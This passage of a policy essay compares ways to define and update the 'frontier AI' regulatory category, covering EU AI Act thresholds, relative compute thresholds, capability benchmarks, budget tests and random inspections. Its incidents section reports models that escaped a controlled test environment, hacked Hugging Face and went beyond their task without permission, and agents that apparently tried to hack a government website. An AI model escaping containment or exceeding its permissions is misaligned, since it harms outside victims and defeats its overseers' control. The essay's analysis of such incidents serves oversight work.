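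The choice could matter if Congress turns the accord into law, because a chip maker has its own interests in which duties the law imposes. Limits on training runs would affect its sales, while rules that apply only to model developers mostly would not.

### Why the 2026 incidents are hard to interpret

The serious incidents that companies and testers disclosed in 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic models that were being tested. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Kahn, OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced stricter test environments and closer monitoring. In August some of its largest training runs were still on hold.

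The incidents may show that the category works, since legislators expected the most capable models to be the most dangerous and two of the leading developers then had the incidents. They may also have been found at those companies because that is where people were looking. Leading developers run many tests of hacking ability, and accidents can happen during those tests that couldn't happen at a company that never runs them. Leading developers also watch their models closely and face reporters' questions when something goes wrong.

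The number of incidents that become public depends on three things:

disclosed incidents = tests run × share that go wrong × share that someone detects and discloses

Suppose a labelled company runs 1,000 risky tests a year, 1% go wrong, and 90% of those failures become public. It will have about nine disclosed incidents a year. An unlabelled company runs 100 risky tests a year, 5% go wrong, and 10% of those failures become public. It will average one disclosed incident every two years, although its tests are five times as likely to go wrong.

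Better data could separate the two readings.

| Data | If the label finds the risk | If incidents appear where people look |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests each developer runs | Labelled firms have more incidents per test | Rates are similar, or higher elsewhere |
| The same test on both groups' models, with the same safeguards | Labelled firms' models break rules or escape more often | Both groups' models do so about equally often |
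| Attacks that victims report and outsiders trace | Nearly all come from labelled firms | Many come from other developers |
| Inspections of randomly chosen unlabelled developers | Inspectors find few unreported incidents | Inspectors find many |

CAISI's tests provide some evidence of the second kind. GLM-5.2 scored lower at building attacks, which supports the first reading, but it refused none of the attack tasks, which shows that weak safeguards are easy to find outside the category. These tests measured what a model does when asked to attack. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the models went beyond their task without permission, and a fair comparison would have to test for that.

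Reports from victims depend less on how closely a developer monitors itself, because an attack on another company leaves traces there. OpenAI, for example, would have found it hard to keep the Hugging Face break-in secret. But someone still has to work out whose model was responsible. In October, the research company Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, according to a CBC report relayed in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Transluce said the tactics were consistent with earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to OpenAI.

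Transluce was right to be cautious, because investigators can recognise the typical behaviour of models they have studied before, and they have studied OpenAI's far more than most. An attack by an unfamiliar model is more likely to stay unattributed or to look like an attack by a familiar one. Victims' reports therefore reduce but do not remove the bias towards well-known companies.

For now, the incidents are good evidence that labelled companies can cause serious harm, but weak evidence that unlabelled ones don't. A regulator could learn a lot from inspecting even ten unlabelled developers chosen at random, because fame wouldn't affect which ones were selected.

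### Present harms and future ones

Gina Helfrich made a broader version of the displacement argument in 2024, objecting that the term "frontier AI" draws attention away from harms that AI already causes and towards hypothetical ones. On this view, those neglected include not only companies but also people, such as job applicants whom a biased system rejects and women whose faces appear in fake sexual images. The models that cause these harms may be small and old.

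The evidence at the time partly supported Helfrich. Even Transformer, in an essay defending thresholds, conceded that the models of 2024 gave someone who wanted a biological weapon little more help than a web search would. It also accepted that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent, and said these need other rules. It defended thresholds on the grounds that regulators should look for catastrophic abilities before anyone has used them, because afterwards is too late.

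The word "hypothetical" describes the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks less well after the events of 2026. AI agents have broken into a real company, and open-weight models can now carry out parts of a network attack that would take an expert many hours. The danger from biological weapons is still largely a forecast, so Helfrich's objection is stronger there.

Rules for frontier developers can coexist with rules on present harms. Anthropic's draft would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights alone. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 while facing legal scrutiny over how its chatbot treats young users, and that scrutiny did not depend on how much compute had gone into the model. But legislators have limited time, so the frontier label could still take attention from present harms. A year of hearings on catastrophic risk could delay a law on hiring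 software even if no one opposed it. Counting hearings, enforcement cases and research grants on present harms before and after 2023 would show whether attention has shifted.

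## How can a designation be designed so that it changes when the facts do?

Officials can adapt a designation by moving the boundary or by reclassifying a company. The 10^26 threshold in the American state laws makes both difficult. Only a new statute can change the figure, and a developer that has trained one model above it seems to stay in the category however far it later falls behind. Other designs adapt more easily, but each has drawbacks.

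### A presumption that officials can adjust

The EU's AI Act can adapt in more ways than any of the state laws. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms improve. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which avoids the full legislative procedure. It can also designate models below the threshold.

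The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure for individual models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. If the provider wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, it must submit the argument with the notification. The model stays in the category unless the provider proves its case.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority and can lead to designation.

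| Route | Who starts it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the threshold | Commission | None by 27 July, and no sign of one since |
| Rebuttal | Provider, when it notifies | No decision apparently made public |
| Designation below the threshold | Commission, sometimes after an alert | No confirmed case |
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | None apparently announced |
| Reassessment | Provider of a designated model, after six months | No confirmed case |

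Some of these routes are too new to judge. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained its full powers a year later. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, though it had already contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

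The Commission may also have settled some cases informally. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for when those fail. Informal talks can be quick, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a provider has persuaded the Commission that it doesn't belong in the category.

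The best argument for the EU's design is that it can correct errors in both directions. Unlike a regulator with only a compute threshold, the Commission could raise the threshold to release outdated models from designation and still designate a small, dangerous one.

The main weakness is that each correction depends on officials having good information and choosing to act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including how much compute they used. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means.

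Under the Act, how a model entered the category also affects how easily it can leave. A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own judgement can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, that model could stay in the category long after better ones appear.

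Under *Article 97*, the Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. If either objected, the power would expire but the threshold would stay in force, and the Commission could no longer change it. A law meant to keep up with the facts would instead let the threshold expire unless someone renewed it.

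Replacing compute as the measure looks harder than changing the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, but it does not mention dropping compute. The Commission has at least studied other measures. A collection of reports from the European Commission (2025) includes one on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on a model's reach.

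### A threshold that moves with the field

A relative threshold rises automatically. The simplest version is

threshold = k × compute used in the largest training run so far

If k is one-tenth and the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 operations. EU law already uses a similar idea when it compares models with the most advanced ones.

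The stable yearly count that Kumar and Manning forecast would give a regulator with a fixed staff a suitably steady workload, and nobody would have to vote on each change.

But a relative threshold releases models just because other models have grown. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, today's largest model will fall below a tenth of the new maximum after

log(10) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.43 years

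or about 17 months. The model will be able to do everything it could do before, and people may still be using it.

The abilities that escape oversight would also grow quickly. Suppose developers get three times as much out of each unit of compute every year. Under a fixed threshold, a model just below the line next year will match one trained with this year's methods on three times the threshold. Under a relative threshold that rises fivefold over the year, it will match one trained with this year's methods on 15 times this year's threshold. That growth may be acceptable for hacking, if defenders have better models by then, but not for help with biological weapons.

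The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 instead used a fixed standard, based on the abilities of 2024 models. A legislature could combine the two approaches, using a relative threshold to decide which models get the closest inspection and a fixed level of ability to decide which remain subject to the basic safety duties.

A relative threshold also gives one company influence over every other company's status. If a company announced a training run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and most of its rivals would fall below it. The threshold would stay too low if the company kept the run secret, so a regulator would need confidential compute figures from the largest developers just to calculate it.

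### Testing what the model can do

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how the developer made it. The White House order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified hacking benchmark. Because they also have to maintain it, they can change the test or the pass mark without a new order.

The argument for this design is that it measures the danger most directly. It would also capture the effects of distillation and longer thinking, which training compute doesn't reflect, as long as the testers gave the model enough time to think.

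Designations are hard to time. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties will probably emerge while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers also disagree about which properties matter and how to detect them. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore don't want these questions to determine whether regulation applies at all, since regulation is partly meant to help answer them. They would cautiously consider an exception for a model that clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. The White House order reduces the delay by letting developers ask about models they are still building, but asking is voluntary.

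Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the pass mark. It also makes a mistaken score hard to challenge, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. MetLife won its case partly because the council had published guidance that a judge could compare with its decision. A developer disputing a secret score would have much less published material to cite. This matters little while the arrangement is voluntary, but would become a serious problem if compulsory duties depended on the score. An agency could keep the questions secret, publish the method and the pass mark, and let independent experts with security clearance review disputed results.

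The order could also make the category serve as a certification. It directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer whose model passed the test might gain customers that its rivals could not reach.

### Testing the company's budget

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed company test would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They define this research as work meant to produce models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The wording is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the budget test with a compute threshold.

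Because the test includes planned spending, it would cover a well-funded newcomer before it finished its first model. A company that spent less than $1 billion one year and planned to do the same the next would leave the category in January without needing anyone's approval.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument for regulating the company is that AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's product can become risky overnight because of something the bank does, so regulators watch the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that AI systems also need continuous monitoring, and that one compromised model can affect the developer's other models.

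Designating companies instead of models also avoids some definitions that are likely to become outdated. If models start to learn continuously while people use them, a regulator applying a training compute threshold would have to decide whether all that use counts as training. Under a model-based rule, a regulator must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in its systems, whatever it calls those systems.

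The main weakness is that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller developers behind the frontier, a problem for which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate company test if only a few such developers are involved, and otherwise large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

They do not directly answer the charge that big companies would capture the regulator, though they do say that a high threshold would spare small companies and so reduce the pressure towards concentration. This is a good reply to the complaint about compliance costs, but it doesn't address companies' influence over the regulator. They estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A regulator that dealt only with those companies could come to favour them, as Anderljung and colleagues feared, and its staff might hope to work for them later.

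### A low line, with heavier duties case by case

Another option is to separate registration from regulation. Every developer whose model took more than, say, 10^25 operations to train would file a short report on its compute, test results and safeguards. The total would include the compute used to train any existing model the developer had modified. The regulator would then decide which developers needed heavier duties. This takes Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as an "initial filter" further, because a high threshold would no longer keep any developer from the regulator's notice.

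The low threshold makes mistakes less harmful, because a harmless developer loses only a few days to paperwork and a dangerous one is at least on the regulator's list. The weakness is that the design relies heavily on the second step. Suppose developers report 200 models a year, ten of them dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged models would be dangerous, so the regulator would have to examine each one again before imposing costly duties. That takes expert staff, and companies would fight the decisions, as the American non-bank financial firms did.

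An expiry date would stop heavy duties from continuing out of habit. For example, a designation could end after two years unless the regulator renewed it with new evidence. For the non-banks, a company stayed designated when the council was divided, but with an expiry date its designation would lapse. However, an understaffed regulator might miss the deadline and release a company that should have stayed designated. A short extension during a review would help, but an unlimited one would again let duties continue out of habit.

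Random checks would show whether the regulator was missing anyone. Suppose 100 registered developers have no heavier duties and five of them are hiding a serious problem.

| Developers inspected at random | Chance of finding at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 30 | 84% |

Ten inspections would probably miss a rare problem but would very likely reveal one that affected at least a quarter of developers. The inspections are meant to estimate how common problems are and to check whether the designation line is in the right place. To catch most individual offenders, inspectors would have to visit most developers.

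A regulator also needs a complete list to sample from. Registration provides one for developers above the low line. Officials could look for developers below it in cloud companies' records of their largest customers or on public sites that host models. The sample has to be random, because inspecting only developers that draw complaints would again focus oversight on the famous ones.

### The four developers again

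Developers A to D show how these designs differ. For the budget test, suppose A spends $5 billion a year on AI research, B $80 million, C $1.5 billion and D $5 million. As before, D has made B's model much better at hacking. In the last column, C has trained nothing new for two years and has cut its research budget to $200 million a year.

| Design | A | B | C | D | C after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
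| EU presumption | In | In unless it rebuts | In | Out unless the Commission acts | In unless the threshold rises |
| Relative threshold, one-tenth of the largest run | In | Just out | In | Just out | Out |
| Hacking benchmark | Depends on score | Depends on score | Depends on score | Probably in, if tested | Changes only if the test does |
| $1 billion budget test | In | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Low line, then case by case | Registers; heavier duties likely | Registers; tests decide | Registers; heavier duties likely | Registers; tests decide | Registers; heavier duties lapse unless renewed |

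D is the hardest case. The Commission could try to designate D's modified model, but D used too little compute to become the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, so it is unclear who would have the duties. The hacking benchmark would identify D only if D agreed to a test. D has to register under the low line because B's compute counts towards D's total.

The last column shows that an automatic exit can come too early. Under both the relative threshold and the budget test, C is released after two years, although its model has not changed. This is sensible if nobody uses the model any more. If millions of people still do, C needs to keep watching for misuse and protecting the model from theft, with a smaller budget for both. Neither test measures how many people use the model, which is a good reason to consider that number before releasing a developer.

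### What flexibility costs

A rule that changes easily is harder to plan for. A developer might start a training run below a relative threshold and finish after the threshold has moved, or design a model for one benchmark and be assessed on another. Regulators could limit this by publishing the threshold once a year and applying the one in force when training started. The final version of SB 1047 took a similar approach to its cost test, which LawAI reports would have used the average price of computing at the start of training.

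Each review also gives companies a chance to lobby, and those near the threshold have the most to gain. The public benefits from a good threshold too, but each person gains so little that few will attend a technical hearing about one. California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to redefine the category before anyone could use it, which suggests that opponents may prefer a fixed rule to one that officials could tighten. An automatic formula leaves less to argue about each year, although companies would lobby hard over its first version.

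Officials may also hesitate to release a company from designation, because they would be blamed if it caused a disaster soon afterwards, while the burden of an unnecessary designation falls mostly on the company. The EU's rebuttal procedure also favors keeping a designation, because a provider has to show that its model is exceptional. But American officials released three of the four designated non-banks and a court released the fourth, so this reluctance can give way to political pressure, and a flexible rule can become too weak as easily as too strict.

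In the United States, letting an agency update a definition also carries a legal risk. LawAI explains that agencies can act faster than Congress and often know more about the subject, but companies can challenge a regulation on grounds that would not work against a statute. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to authorise major decisions clearly. LawAI points out that a statute can set a broad definition and let an agency update a more detailed one. A court would be less likely to strike down an update if the statute stated which figures the agency could change, how far, and on what evidence.

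### Persistence, feedback and displacement

Expiry dates are the best way to keep a designation from outlasting the facts behind it, because someone has to produce new evidence to keep a company in the category. The relative threshold and the budget test also remove companies from the category automatically, but based on facts that may have little to do with danger. The EU's legal tools can prevent outdated designations, but only if officials use them. None of these designs would replace a bad measure by itself. Random checks come closest, because they could show that the most serious problems were at developers the measure had missed.

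Whether a designation entrenches the companies it covers depends more on what the status brings than on how a company gets it. Any of these designs could do so if the status brought customers or legal protection. The risk is clearest for the White House's hacking benchmark, because hospitals and utilities might get help to use the models that pass it. Registration is less likely to become a mark of quality if dozens of developers have to register, unless buyers start to treat the heavier duties as a mark of quality.

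Random checks are the only part of these designs that directly addresses displacement, since they reserve some of the regulator's time for developers that nobody is worried about. The scientific panel could also draw attention to a neglected model, but only if its members knew about it. A relative threshold or a budget test would not reduce displacement, because each only changes how the largest developers are identified. A capability test could help if officials looked for models to test, as the British and American institutes did with Chinese open-weight models. If developers have to volunteer, the ones that most need testing may never do so.
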